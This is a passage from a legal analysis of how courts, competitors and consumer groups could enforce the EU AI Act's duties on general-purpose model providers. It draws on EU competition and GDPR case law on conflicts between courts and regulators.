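The copyright duty fits well, since recital 106 refers to a "level playing field" between providers. A provider that ignores opt-outs gets its training data more cheaply than one that respects them. Recital 107 does not mention competition, but Nordemann and Rasouli argue that rightholders are also market participants because they license their works. They add that German courts sometimes treat companies at different levels of a supply chain as competitors. A publisher that sells licences to AI developers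 might therefore be able to sue as a competitor (Wolters Kluwer).

The main precedent is *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), which the Court of Justice decided in October 2024. A pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon, and a competing pharmacist sued him for processing customers' health data without their consent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has its own authorities, and it gives remedies to the people whose data a company processes, not to the company's competitors. The Court nevertheless held that the GDPR does not prevent member states from letting competitors sue over breaches as unfair competition.

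The GDPR's right to complain, like Article 85 of the AI Act, leaves other remedies intact, and the GDPR's rules on remedies are much more detailed. Nordemann and Rasouli conclude that if those detailed rules do not exclude competitors' lawsuits, the AI Act's sparse ones should not either. But the GDPR already lets individuals sue and claim damages, so *Lindenapotheke* only added competitors as claimants. Under Chapter V of the AI Act, competitors' lawsuits might introduce private litigation where the legislature wanted none. *Lindenapotheke* makes it less likely that the legislature wanted none, but does not rule it out.

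*Lindenapotheke* allows these lawsuits but doesn't require a member state with no equivalent of section 3a to create one. A competitor might therefore be able to sue in Germany but not elsewhere, which would give some national courts far more influence over the duties than others.

Competitors can seek injunctions and damages. The UWG also allows for the confiscation of profits, which Nordemann and Rasouli think could interest claimants. But only certain associations can demand it, and the money goes to the German federal budget, so a publisher would gain little from it beyond deterrence.

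### Collective actions by consumer groups

Article 110 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) amends Directive (EU) 2020/1828, the Representative Actions Directive. The Digital Omnibus set 27 July 2026 as the date from which Article 110 applies.

Under the directive, organisations that a member state has recognised as "qualified entities" can sue a trader for breaking one of the listed laws if the breach harms or may harm the collective interests of consumers. To obtain an injunction, they don't have to prove that a consumer suffered a loss or that the trader was at fault. They can also seek redress, such as compensation or refunds, but only if consumers already have a right to it under EU or national law, so an injunction is the more realistic remedy for a breach of Chapter V.

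Unlike claimants under section 823(2), consumer groups would not have to show that Article 55 protects particular individuals. For example, a group might argue that a provider released a model for a popular chatbot without properly assessing the risk of harmful manipulation. The judge would have to decide whether this threatened consumers' collective interests and whether the provider had met its duty to "assess and mitigate" the risk. Copyright claims fit this kind of action less well, because newspapers and professional novelists are not acting as consumers when they defend their works.

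A provider could reply that Article 110 was meant for other parts of the Act, such as the ban on manipulative AI systems, and that Article 88 still reserves Chapter V to the Commission. This is less convincing because the directive's list includes only particular articles or chapters of several other laws, so the legislature could have left out Chapter V in the same way.

### Product liability

The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A model inside a chatbot or another product can count as a component, so its developer may be liable alongside the company that sells the finished product. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

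Only individuals can claim compensation, which covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. The directive does not cover property used only for work, data used for professional purposes, or purely financial losses such as lost licence fees. The claimant must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not need to prove fault.

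A breach of Article 55 could make a defect easier to prove. A court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the risk of the damage the claimant suffered, though the provider can try to rebut this presumption. Suppose a model helps someone make a toxic gas that injures the neighbours. If the neighbours show that the provider failed to mitigate chemical risks as Article 55 requires, they might benefit from the presumption. They would still have to link the defect to their injuries, although the directive also allows courts to ease this burden when a case is technically very complex.

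Once claimants have made a plausible case, they can also ask the court to order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. If the provider refuses, the court presumes a defect. For outsiders, this could matter as much as the presumption about safety rules.

Article 88 is least likely to block this route, because the court would be awarding compensation under another law and would interpret Article 55 only as one step in that decision. Recital 9 of the AI Act also states that existing rights to compensation for defective products remain unaffected. It is less certain that Article 55 counts as a mandatory product safety requirement. It concerns large-scale risks at Union level, so a provider could argue that it protects society as a whole rather than the neighbours.

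### Why claims under Article 55 are weaker

The same problem affects section 823(2). Recitals 106 and 107 identify competitors and copyright holders as beneficiaries of the duties in Article 53, but Article 55 names no such group. The Act defines systemic risk partly by its effects on public health, public security and society as a whole. Protecting the public also protects the individuals in it, as the court accepted for car buyers in *QB*, but those buyers had a certificate from the manufacturer. The victim of a cyberattack that a model helped to carry out may never have dealt with the model's provider.

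Of the duties in Article 55, risk mitigation has the best chance of counting as protection for individuals, because its purpose is to prevent harm. Incident reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, so a private person has little basis for demanding one. The security duty covers the model and its infrastructure, but a victim could argue that it exists to stop thieves from using a stolen model against others.

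Unfair competition law offers a partial alternative. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne has allowed a claim under section 3a for a breach of German product safety law, according to Nordemann and Rasouli. A competitor could argue by analogy that risk mitigation protects consumers in the market, though this is harder to argue if the main danger is to people who have never used the model.

People who suffer physical injury or property damage may not need a protective law, because they can sue for negligence under section 823(1) of the German Civil Code. A judge could then use Article 55 as evidence of what a careful provider should have done. That would give a German court another reason to interpret the article, even though it would not be enforcing it directly.

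### A competitor sues over a missing summary

Suppose a small AI developer in Hamburg sells a language model to German businesses. A larger provider with its European headquarters in Dublin releases a competing model in September 2026 without publishing a summary of its training content. The Hamburg company wants a court to stop the provider from offering the model in Germany until it publishes the summary. Because the model is new, the provider cannot rely on the later deadline for older models.

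The Hamburg company would have trouble under section 823(2), since it owns none of the works in the training data and recital 107 does not clearly protect it. Section 3a of the UWG is more promising, because the company competes with the provider for the same customers and can rely on the effects on publishers, who need the summary to decide whether to demand licences or sue. The judge would still have to accept Nordemann and Rasouli's view that the summary duty regulates market conduct.

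The company would normally send a cease-and-desist notice first. The law firm Heuking warned in July 2026 that breaches of the AI Act could lead to many such notices, particularly over unlabelled deepfakes, which are easy to find online. A missing summary is also easy to spot. But a notice can be abusive if the sender has hardly any economic interest in the breach and acts mainly for other reasons, and the recipient can then reclaim its defence costs. A notice from a direct competitor with real customers should be unlikely to count as abusive.

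If the provider refuses to comply, the company can apply for a preliminary injunction, and German unfair competition law presumes the matter is urgent. The provider will probably argue that Article 88 reserves the case for the Commission. On the better reading, the judge should reject this defence, but another judge could reasonably disagree. The judge could refer the question to the Court of Justice, but would not have to in urgent proceedings if the parties can reopen the question in a full trial. A national order could therefore take effect long before the Court of Justice rules. Bits of Freedom obtained its order against Meta in about a week and a half, according to Jahangir's interview with Zenger.

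If the provider has published no summary at all, the breach is clear. The judge could bar it from offering the model in Germany until it publishes one, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Damages are less likely, because the Hamburg company would have to show that the missing summary lost it sales. The injunction would also be a serious risk for the company, which must compensate the provider for its losses if a court later finds that the injunction was unjustified from the start. If the model is popular, that compensation could bankrupt a small competitor.

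The order would apply only in Germany, but a summary published for German users is available everywhere. The DSA Newsletter similarly says that complying with a DSA injunction in one country often means complying in others too. The reporter Brandstätter (2026) instead warns that private lawsuits under the DSA could create inconsistent obligations. Either outcome is possible for training summaries. A full summary may satisfy every court, but a two-page one would leave each judge to decide whether it is "sufficiently detailed".

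## How competition law handles courts and regulators that disagree

Competition law has dealt with this problem for decades. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and Article 102 bans the abuse of a dominant market position. The Commission, national competition authorities and national courts all apply these articles, and private parties can rely on them directly in a lawsuit. A judge in Madrid and an official in Brussels can therefore examine the same contract at the same time. The judge's options then depend mostly on how far the Commission has got with its own case.

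### While the Commission is still deciding

*Stergios Delimitis v Henninger Brau AG* (1991) concerned a pub's contract to buy its beer from one brewery. The Court of Justice told national judges to avoid rulings that would conflict with a decision the Commission was contemplating, because a court might otherwise enforce a contract that the Commission was about to prohibit. A judge can still decide the case without waiting if the contract is so clearly lawful or unlawful that the Commission is very unlikely to disagree.

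The legislature later put this rule into Article 16 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003), which the European Commission (2026) still treats as the basis of its powers in this field. The duty applies once the Commission has opened proceedings, and the court "may assess whether it is necessary to stay its proceedings". This only works if judges know that a case is open, a point the Commission raised in the preamble to its 2004 regulation on how it opens and conducts cases.

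Once the Commission opens proceedings in a case, national competition authorities lose their power to apply the two articles to it, while national courts keep theirs. This fits the narrower reading of Article 88 of the AI Act, under which the Commission's "exclusive" powers shut out other authorities but not courts. The comparison is imperfect because Regulation 1/2003 expressly gives national courts the power to apply the competition rules, and the AI Act has no equivalent provision for Chapter V.

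Article 15 of the regulation also lets a judge ask the Commission for information or for its opinion on a point of law. The Commission aims to supply information within a month and an opinion within four, which is much faster than a preliminary reference, but the opinion does not bind the judge. The Commission can submit written observations uninvited where consistent application of the rules requires it. Member states must send it a copy of every written judgment that applies the two articles, so it can learn when a court has disagreed with it.

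### Once the Commission has decided

The main case on existing decisions concerned freezers that HB, a Unilever company and Ireland's leading ice cream maker, supplied to shops free or at a nominal rent. HB did so on condition that the shops kept only its products in them. Masterfoods, a subsidiary of Mars, sued in 1990. The Irish High Court ruled for HB in 1992 and barred Masterfoods from persuading shops to break the condition. In 1998 the Commission decided that the condition broke both articles. By then Masterfoods had appealed to the Irish Supreme Court, which asked the Court of Justice what to do.

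The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Masterfoods Ltd v HB Ice Cream Ltd* (2000) that a national court cannot contradict a Commission decision on the same agreement, even if a lower court has already ruled the other way. The Commission, however, may contradict a national judgment. The Court based this on legal certainty and on sincere cooperation, the treaty duty of EU and national bodies, including courts, to assist one another and not to undermine EU law.

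HB had challenged the Commission's decision, and a judge at the EU's lower court had suspended it in the meantime. The Irish judges still could not contradict the decision, because EU decisions count as lawful until an EU court annuls them or the institution that made them withdraws them. If a lawsuit depends on whether the decision is valid, the national judge should normally wait for the challenge to end, but can instead refer the question of validity to the Court of Justice. A judge who waits must also consider temporary measures to protect the parties.

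The wait can be long. The EU courts did not finally reject HB's challenge until 2006, sixteen years after the first lawsuit. A company that misses the two-month deadline for challenging a decision generally cannot attack it later in a national court.

The Commission also changed its view of HB's arrangements. It objected to them in 1993, announced in 1995 that it intended to approve a revised version, and objected again in 1997. A judge who had treated the 1995 announcement as binding would have followed a view that the Commission abandoned two years later. This is a good reason to bind courts only to formal decisions, and not to what the AI Office tells a provider in a compliance dialogue.

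The duty not to contradict the Commission is also narrower than it sounds. In *Inntrepreneur v Crehan* (2006), Britain's highest court considered a Commission decision that the brewer Whitbread's pub contracts broke the competition rules, but the dispute before the court concerned another company's contracts. According to the Estates Gazette report, the court held that there could be no conflict unless the legal and factual context was "completely identical", so British judges could reach their own conclusion.

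*H J Banks and Co Ltd v British Coal Corporation* sets a similar limit. Judges may depart from findings that carried no weight in the Commission's decision, but should pause and inquire before departing from findings that influenced it. Komninos (2007), in *Effect of Commission decisions on private antitrust litigation*, likewise argues that national courts are independent of the Commission and that *Masterfoods* does not give public enforcement general priority over private lawsuits.

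### Decisions by national authorities

Under Article 9 of the EU's Damages Directive, a national competition authority's decision carries less weight in other member states than at home. If a German authority finds a breach and its decision becomes final, a German court hearing a damages claim must treat the breach as proved. A Dutch court must be able to accept the same decision as at least prima facie evidence, which is sufficient unless the other side rebuts it.

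The rule applies only to damages claims. Wolters Kluwer's *No binding effect of NCA decisions* explains that the Court of Justice held, in a case about the oil company Repsol, that the directive does not apply when a claimant asks a court to declare a contract void. For the rule to apply, the breach in the lawsuit must also match the one in the authority's decision. The AI Act has no comparable rule on evidence for lawsuits over the duties on general-purpose AI models.

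### When a case ends in commitments

The Commission often closes a competition case without finding a breach. The company offers commitments, such as changing a contract, and the Commission makes them legally binding. It did this with Repsol in 2006, after objecting to the length of the company's exclusive supply contracts with Spanish petrol stations. Some tenants still wanted a court to declare their 25-year contract void.

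In *Gasorba* (2017), the Court of Justice held that national courts may find an agreement unlawful even after the Commission has accepted commitments on it. Chillin'Competition, a blog by competition lawyers, considered the ruling among the most predictable of 2017 (*On Case C‑547/16, Gasorba and others v Repsol* (2017)). When the Commission accepts commitments, it decides only that it has no further reason to act, not that the conduct was lawful. National judges must still take its preliminary concerns into account, as an indication of a breach or even prima facie evidence. Spain's Supreme Court then declared the contract void, according to Mondaq.

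The Court limited this freedom three years later in a case brought by the French broadcaster Canal+. Paramount had promised the Commission that it would stop enforcing clauses that kept pay-TV services within national borders. Canal+ had paid for exclusive rights in France and depended on those clauses. Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 9 December 2020*, a national court cannot order a company to break its commitments, and it cannot declare the conduct lawful while the Commission might still reopen the case. National courts therefore could not protect Canal+'s contract, so the Court annulled the Commission's decision as disproportionate.

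Once the Commission has accepted a company's commitments, a national court can therefore be stricter than the Commission but not more lenient. This matters for Article 55 of the AI Act, because Article 93 also lets the Commission make a provider's commitments on systemic risk binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. If *Gasorba* applies by analogy, a provider that gives such commitments could still lose a lawsuit over the same risk.

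### When one authority interprets another's law

In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, decided that Facebook was abusing its market power, partly because its terms of use broke the GDPR. Data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, so Facebook's owner, Meta, argued that a competition authority had no right to interpret it.

In *Meta Platforms Inc and Others v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed a competition authority to find a breach of the GDPR where its own case required it, subject to the duty of sincere cooperation with data protection authorities. If the responsible data protection authority has already ruled on the same or similar terms of use, the competition authority cannot depart from that decision. It must consult the data protection authorities if it is unsure what such a decision covers, if they are already investigating,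 or if they have not yet acted but it suspects a breach. It can go ahead if they raise no objection or do not reply within a reasonable time.

A national authority interpreting Article 53 while investigating a recruitment tool would probably have to consult the AI Office in the same way. The commentary *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* suggests that the reasoning could also apply to the Commission when it enforces competition law. It is less certain whether the reasoning extends to judges, since the Court was writing about regulators. But the Court derived detailed duties to consult and to wait from sincere cooperation, although no clause spelled them out.

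### Nearly nine years of disagreement over Booking.com

The dispute over Booking.com's contracts shows what happens when the Commission does not take a decision. Booking.com, which is based in Amsterdam, charges hotels a commission on each reservation. Until 30 June 2015, a "wide" parity clause required hotels to give Booking.com their lowest price (Greubel, 2026, *Booking.com muss Schadenersatz wegen Bestpreisklauseln zahlen*). From 1 July, a "narrow" clause only stopped them from charging less for direct bookings. The French, Italian and Swedish competition authorities had accepted this change as a commitment in April 2015, and Booking.com then introduced it across Europe.

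The Bundeskartellamt disagreed and banned the narrow clause in December 2015. Booking.com stopped using it in Germany in February 2016 (Koster, 2021). In June 2019 the Higher Regional Court of Düsseldorf annulled the ban. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, the judges considered the clause necessary to prevent free-riding, where a guest finds a hotel on Booking.com but books more cheaply on the hotel's own site, so the platform earns nothing. Germany's Federal Court of Justice restored the ban in May 2021 (K&L Gates, *Narrow Best Price Clauses Between Platforms and Hotels*, 2021).

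Elsewhere the outcome varied by country. France, Austria, Italy and Belgium passed laws banning the narrow clause between 2015 and 2018. The Swedish authority accepted the clause in 2015, but a court prohibited it in 2018 at the request of a hotel association. An appeal court lifted the prohibition in 2019. Booking.com kept the clause where it could, except in Germany. The Düsseldorf ruling allowed the company to bring the clause back there, but Booking.com told TechRound that it has not used it in Germany since 2016.

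In *Online accommodation reservation platforms* (September 2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that neither the wide nor the narrow clause could in principle count as an "ancillary restraint", a restriction that escapes the ban because a lawful business needs it to function. The court said that hotel booking platforms may benefit consumers, but that nobody had established that the platforms need the clauses to survive.

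Eight years and nine months passed between the German ban and this ruling. That figure slightly overstates the divergence, because the French, Italian and Swedish authorities had accepted commitments without finding the narrow clause lawful. The clearest conflict was within Germany, where two courts answered the same legal question in opposite ways and the wrong answer stood for almost two years.

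The disagreement lasted because the Commission never adopted a decision on the clauses that judges would have had to follow under Article 16, and because the German courts ruled without asking the Court of Justice, even though the Federal Court of Justice was the final court of appeal. The question reached the Court of Justice only because Booking.com sued in Amsterdam for a declaration that its clauses were valid. Wolters Kluwer's *Case C-264/23 Booking.com* describes this lawsuit as an attempt to obtain final clarification.

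Legislation produced a uniform practice. The Digital Markets Act bans both kinds of parity clause for the largest platforms. Booking.com complied by removing all parity clauses from its general terms as of 2 December 2024, according to the hotels' presentation *Damages claims of hotels against Booking.com*.

The lawsuits also continued after the 2024 ruling. In December 2025, a Berlin court held that Booking.com had to compensate German hotels, though the ruling was not yet final (Hotelverband Deutschland (IHA)'s *Landgericht Berlin verurteilt Booking.com zu Schadenersatz gegenüber deutschen Hotels* (2025)). According to PPC Land's *Berlin court rules 1,099 hotels can claim damages from Booking.com*, 1,099 of the 1,288 claimants succeeded. The court left the amounts of compensation for later proceedings.

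In March 2026, the Amsterdam District Court declined to follow the German findings in a parallel case about the same clauses. The German hotel association, which supports the claimants, calls this decision "legally flawed" under the Damages Directive (Hotelverband Deutschland (IHA)'s *Amsterdam District Court wants to decide factual and legal issues independently* (2026)). Booking.com says that the hotels had not yet provided enough evidence, and that the court questioned whether the German rulings had defined the market too narrowly (AltexSoft's *Booking Wins Partial Court Support in Hotel Pricing Clause Fight*).

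Both accounts come from interested parties, but if Booking.com's is right, the remaining disagreement is mainly about evidence. The Court of Justice settled whether platforms can defend the clauses as ancillary restraints, but left national judges to assess the clauses' effect on each market. A Dutch judge can therefore find a foreign authority's analysis unconvincing without interpreting Article 101 differently. More rulings will follow, because 18,135 European hotels have joined another claim in Amsterdam, with a first hearing expected in 2027 (vimatisko.gr's *Booking.com* (2026)).

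Only the Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose AI models, so national authorities could not disagree with each other as they did in 2015, but courts still could, as those in Düsseldorf, Karlsruhe, Berlin and Amsterdam did.

### What the AI Act leaves out

The legislature had already extended the competition rules to digital regulation twice in 2022. Article 39 of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) reproduces nearly all of these rules, and it came up before the Higher Regional Court of Cologne in a case about Meta's AI training. Article 82 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) contains the two central prohibitions but much less on communication between judges and the Commission.

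| Rule | Competition law | DMA | DSA | AI Act duties on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts may not contradict a Commission decision | Yes | Yes | Yes | No clause |
| Courts must avoid conflict with a decision the Commission is contemplating | Yes | Yes | Yes | No clause |
| Courts may ask the Commission for information or an opinion | Yes | Yes | No clause | No clause |
| The Commission may submit observations uninvited | Yes | Yes | Only when a court is asked to restrict access to a service | No clause |
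| Member states must send judgments to the Commission | Yes | Yes | No clause | No clause |

The AI Act adopted in 2024 has no such clause for model providers, and the Digital Omnibus did not add one. A claimant could argue that the omission was deliberate, since the legislature had recent examples to copy in the DMA and the DSA. It may also have been an oversight, because the legislature added Chapter V late in the negotiations.

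The reason for the omission may not matter much, because sincere cooperation is a treaty duty, and an ordinary regulation such as the AI Act cannot remove it by failing to mention it. *Masterfoods* came before Regulation 1/2003, so the Court of Justice developed the rule without a clause, and it later described Article 16 as a codification of its case law. National judges also have no power to declare an EU decision invalid, whatever the field.

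There are two reasons for caution. First, the Court in *Masterfoods* relied partly on the fact that the treaty itself assigns competition policy to the Commission, whereas the Commission's role under Chapter V comes only from the AI Act. Second, sincere cooperation does not always require judges to wait. In *SFEI and others v La Poste and others*, a 1996 case about state subsidies, the Court held that a national judge did not have to pause while the Commission was deciding whether a measure counted as aid. Judges in such cases have the separate job of protecting competitors from subsidies paid without notice to the Commission.

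So the ban on contradicting a final Commission decision very probably applies to Articles 53 and 55 too. The duty to avoid conflict with a future decision probably applies to them as well, but there a judge has more room to argue that urgent protection comes first.

The duty of sincere cooperation also fills part of the gap in communication. In *Zwartveld* (1990), the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to help a Dutch judge who was investigating fraud in the fishing industry and wanted its inspection reports. A judge hearing a case about an AI model could therefore ask the Commission for information without a special clause, although the Commission could refuse for strong reasons, such as protecting its own work. The duty does not clearly give the Commission a right to address the court uninvited. It also does not set up a routine for member states to forward judgments, so the AI Office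 might learn about a ruling on Article 55 from the press.

Under Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003, the Commission can formally decide that an agreement does not break competition rules, and courts must then respect that decision. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand changes, fine a provider or accept commitments, but it cannot declare that a provider has complied. If a German court is too lenient, the Commission can therefore find a breach that future judges will have to follow, but it has no equivalent decision to correct a court that is too strict.

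### Three lawsuits under Article 55

Suppose a German consumer group asks a court to stop a provider from offering a model for chatbots until the provider deals properly with the risk of harmful manipulation. If the court can hear the claim, the judge's options depend on the Commission.

If the Commission has fined the provider for failing to mitigate this risk, the judge cannot then hold that the provider complied with Article 55. The group still has to show that the breach threatens consumers' collective interests, because the Commission did not need to decide that. If the provider challenges the fine, the judge should normally wait for the outcome or refer the question of validity, and must consider temporary protection, such as requiring the provider to restrict certain uses of the model in the meantime.

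The provider's best defence may be to release a new model. If the fine concerned the previous version, the facts are no longer identical, and on the reasoning in *Crehan* the judge could examine the new version from scratch. This problem is seldom as serious in competition cases because the products change more slowly. HB's freezers, for example, changed much less between 1990 and 1998 than a chatbot does in a year. The Commission could reduce the problem by explaining in its decision what "assess and mitigate" requires in general. A judge would then find it harder to reject that explanation without referring a question to the Court of Justice.

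**The Commission has opened an investigation.** The judge has to avoid a conflict without knowing how the investigation will end. A sensible first step would be to ask the Commission about its timetable and provisional view. If the breach is obvious, for instance because the provider never assessed manipulation, *Delimitis* suggests that the judge can go ahead. The judge can also dismiss the claim for a reason unrelated to Article 55. In a less clear case, it is safer to pause the proceedings, ideally with temporary measures and a date for reviewing the pause.

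In competition law, the duty arises when the Commission formally opens proceedings, and a request for information does not necessarily mean that it has. The AI Office's first requests to providers in August 2026 would therefore probably not be enough to pause a lawsuit. If they were, a provider could use a routine questionnaire to delay a claim for years.

**If the Commission has not acted**, the judge can interpret Article 55 independently, subject to the Court of Justice. The provider might produce a letter from the AI Office describing the provider's safeguards as adequate. In competition cases, the Commission used to tell companies in informal "comfort letters" that it saw no reason to act. In 1980, in cases about perfume distributors, the Court of Justice held that these letters did not bind national courts, though judges could take them into account as part of the facts. An AI Office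 letter should have the same status, so the judge can give it weight but the consumer group can contest it.

If the judge reads Article 55 more strictly than the AI Office does, the provider can appeal and ask the higher court to refer the question to the EU Court of Justice. It could also seek a declaration from a court in its home country and hope that this court refers the question. Booking.com got a ruling from the Court of Justice that way, although it lost.

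## How data protection regulators settle disputes over one company

National authorities enforce the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and the Commission can't take a case away from them as it can in competition law. When a company operates across the EU, these authorities have to agree on a single decision, and if they can't agree, they vote. Some of Europe's largest privacy cases ended in such votes. These cases show how quickly regulators can settle on one reading of a duty and what courts do with the result.

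### From draft to binding decision

Under the one-stop-shop procedure, a company deals with one lead authority, in the country of its main EU establishment. For Meta, Google and TikTok, this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. *Explaining one-stop-shop* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the commission issues 66% of GDPR fines. People can still complain to the authority in their own country, which passes a cross-border complaint to the lead authority but keeps a say in the outcome.

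The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. An objection must be "relevant and reasoned", meaning that it explains what is wrong with the draft and why this endangers people's rights. If nobody objects, the draft binds them all. If an authority objects, the lead authority can revise the draft, and the others then have two weeks to object again. If the lead authority rejects the objection, it must send the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the heads of the national authorities.

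Article 65 of the GDPR gives the Board one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, and a second month if the matter is complex. If the Board hasn't decided by then, it has two more weeks to do so by simple majority (EDPB (2026)). The Board rules only on the objections, and its ruling binds every authority involved. The lead authority then has a month to issue a final decision based on that ruling.

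Under Article 66, an authority that considers a case too urgent for the usual procedure can order temporary measures in its own country for up to three months. It can also ask the Board for an urgent binding decision, which the Board adopts by simple majority within two weeks. In 2021 Hamburg's authority barred Facebook from using WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes and asked the Board to extend the ban across the EU. The Board refused because it had not yet seen proof of an infringement or of urgency.

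### WhatsApp's privacy notice

The Irish authority opened an investigation into WhatsApp in December 2018. It examined whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data, including non-users whose phone numbers were in a user's contact list. In December 2020 the authority circulated a draft that proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million.

Several authorities objected to the Irish draft. It treated non-users' phone numbers as anonymous once WhatsApp had scrambled them, which reduced what WhatsApp had to tell those people. The objectors thought WhatsApp could still link the scrambled numbers to individuals. They also thought WhatsApp had failed to explain which "legitimate interests" it relied on, and that the fine was too low for a company owned by Facebook.

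The Board largely agreed with them on 28 July 2021. It told Ireland to find additional infringements and impose a much higher fine, as PPC Land's *Europe's top court hands data controllers new weapon against privacy watchdogs* recounts. It also cut the time WhatsApp had to comply from six months to three. In September 2021, Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million, four and a half times the top of its original range.

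The authorities' argument over scrambled numbers was a real divergence, because they disagreed about what counts as personal data. Their disagreement over the fine was partly about how serious the same facts were.

### Meta's legal basis for advertising

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. A company needs a legal basis to use personal data, such as the person's consent or the need to perform a contract. Meta had just switched from consent to contract, arguing that personalised advertising was part of the service its users had signed up for.

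Ireland accepted that theory in principle. In its draft decisions, it proposed fining Meta only for explaining its legal basis badly. Other authorities replied that people join Facebook to keep in touch, not to receive personalised advertising, so the contract could not justify the advertising. In December 2022 the Board agreed with them and ordered higher fines. Ireland announced the final decisions on Facebook and Instagram on 4 January 2023. Later that month it fined WhatsApp €5.5 million for relying on its contract with users to justify using their data to improve its service.

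| Dispute | Start | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine | Time from start to final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, transparency | December 2018 | €30–50 million | €225 million | 2 years 9 months |
| Facebook, advertising | May 2018 | €28–36 million | €210 million | 4 years 7 months |
| Instagram, advertising | May 2018 | €18–23 million | €180 million | 4 years 7 months |

Disagreement between regulators explains only a small part of these delays. Ireland took two years to produce its WhatsApp draft, and the remaining steps took about nine months. It circulated the Facebook draft in October 2021, more than three years after the complaint, and the remaining steps took 15 months. In both cases, the stage when authorities could object and vote took roughly a quarter of the total time.

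The Board's decision did not settle the law either, and data protection authorities cannot refer questions to the Court of Justice. The question reached the Court only when judges in Düsseldorf referred it in Germany's competition case against Facebook. In July 2023, five years after noyb had complained, the Court held in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* that a contract justifies only processing that is objectively indispensable to the service, and it doubted that personalised content met this test. This supported the Board's reading.

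By then Meta had moved to another legal basis, its own "legitimate interests", which Norway's authority also considered unlawful. (Norway applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area, or EEA.) In July 2023 the authority used Article 66 to ban such advertising in Norway for three months, and it later asked the Board for a lasting ban across the EEA. On 27 October the Board ordered Ireland to impose one within two weeks. The urgent route took less than four months, partly because the Board and the Court of Justice had already settled most of the legal questions.

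### Challenges to the Board in court

The Irish authority took the Board to court. In the Meta cases, the Board had told it to change its conclusions and to carry out new investigations into how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used people's data (Law Society of Ireland's *DPC’s challenge to EDPB powers dismissed* (2025)). The authority argued that the Board had no power to order new investigations. The General Court of the European Union disagreed in *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* (2025), ruling that the Board may instruct a lead authority to widen its investigation and write a new draft. Otherwise a lead authority could keep a difficult question from the Board by not investigating it.

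Companies had more trouble getting courts to hear their challenges. WhatsApp challenged the Board's 2021 decision, but in December 2022 the General Court dismissed the case without examining its merits. It held that WhatsApp could contest only the final Irish decision, before an Irish judge. On 10 February 2026, more than seven years after the investigation began, the Court of Justice reversed this because the Board's decision had left Ireland no discretion over the result. The General Court must now decide whether WhatsApp broke the relevant rules, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The action brought by WhatsApp Ireland against Binding Decision 1/2021* (2026). Meta's challenges to the Facebook and Instagram advertising decisions were also still pending when the Board published its annual report, *Clarity in action* (2026).

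WhatsApp welcomed the ruling as a way to hold an "unelected authority" to account, according to The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026). The right to challenge probably comes with the same two-month deadline as a challenge to a Commission decision, and the same risk for a company that misses it.

These challenges also delay payment. Ireland has imposed about €4.5 billion in data protection fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million of that, in part because an Irish court must confirm each fine first (The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026)). In March 2026 a Luxembourg court agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR but annulled its €746 million fine, because the authority had not examined whether Amazon was at least negligent (PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*). The Commission will also have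 to prove negligence or intent before it fines a model provider.

### How other readings get in

Authorities other than the lead can sometimes take a company to court themselves. Belgium's authority went to court in 2015, before the GDPR applied, over Facebook's tracking of Belgian internet users, and Facebook later argued that only Ireland's authority could pursue the case. In June 2021 the Court of Justice held in *Facebook Ireland* (C-645/19) that an authority other than the lead can sue in its own national courts, but only where the GDPR gives it the power to act and it has followed the cooperation rules.

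Another authority can still act in three main situations: when a case concerns only an establishment in its own country or substantially affects only people there, when the matter is urgent, or when the lead authority decides not to handle the case. These exceptions are narrow for a service used all over Europe. Norway had to rely on urgency because Facebook's advertising was plainly not a local matter.

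Courts have much more freedom than authorities to reach different conclusions. In a Hungarian case, a shareholder asked a company for the recording of its general meeting and received only the parts in which he had spoken. He complained to the data protection authority, which rejected his complaint, and he also sued the company. A civil court ruled that the company had violated his right of access to his data while another court was still reviewing the authority's decision. The reviewing court asked the Court of Justice which procedure took precedence.

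The EU Court of Justice ruled in January 2023 (C-132/21) that neither a complaint to a regulator nor a lawsuit against the company takes priority. A person can pursue both at the same time, and each procedure is independent. Member states must ensure that these parallel routes do not undermine consistent protection, but the GDPR provides little help. It lets a court pause its proceedings when a similar case is pending in another member state's court, but has no equivalent rule for when a regulator is investigating.

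Meta's advertising shows how this can produce contradictory readings. Max Schrems, who founded noyb, sued Facebook in Vienna while Ireland was still working on noyb's complaint. In December 2020 Vienna's appeal court accepted that the contract with users could justify personalised advertising. Two years later the Board reached the opposite conclusion about the same legal basis. Austria's Supreme Court had meanwhile doubted the appeal court's view and referred the question to the Court of Justice. The system is meant to work this way, but only a court can make such a referral.

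### Italy's case against OpenAI

The GDPR does not specify what happens to a pending case when the company acquires a lead authority. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so any national authority could act against it. On 20 March 2023 a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April and ordered OpenAI to make several changes.

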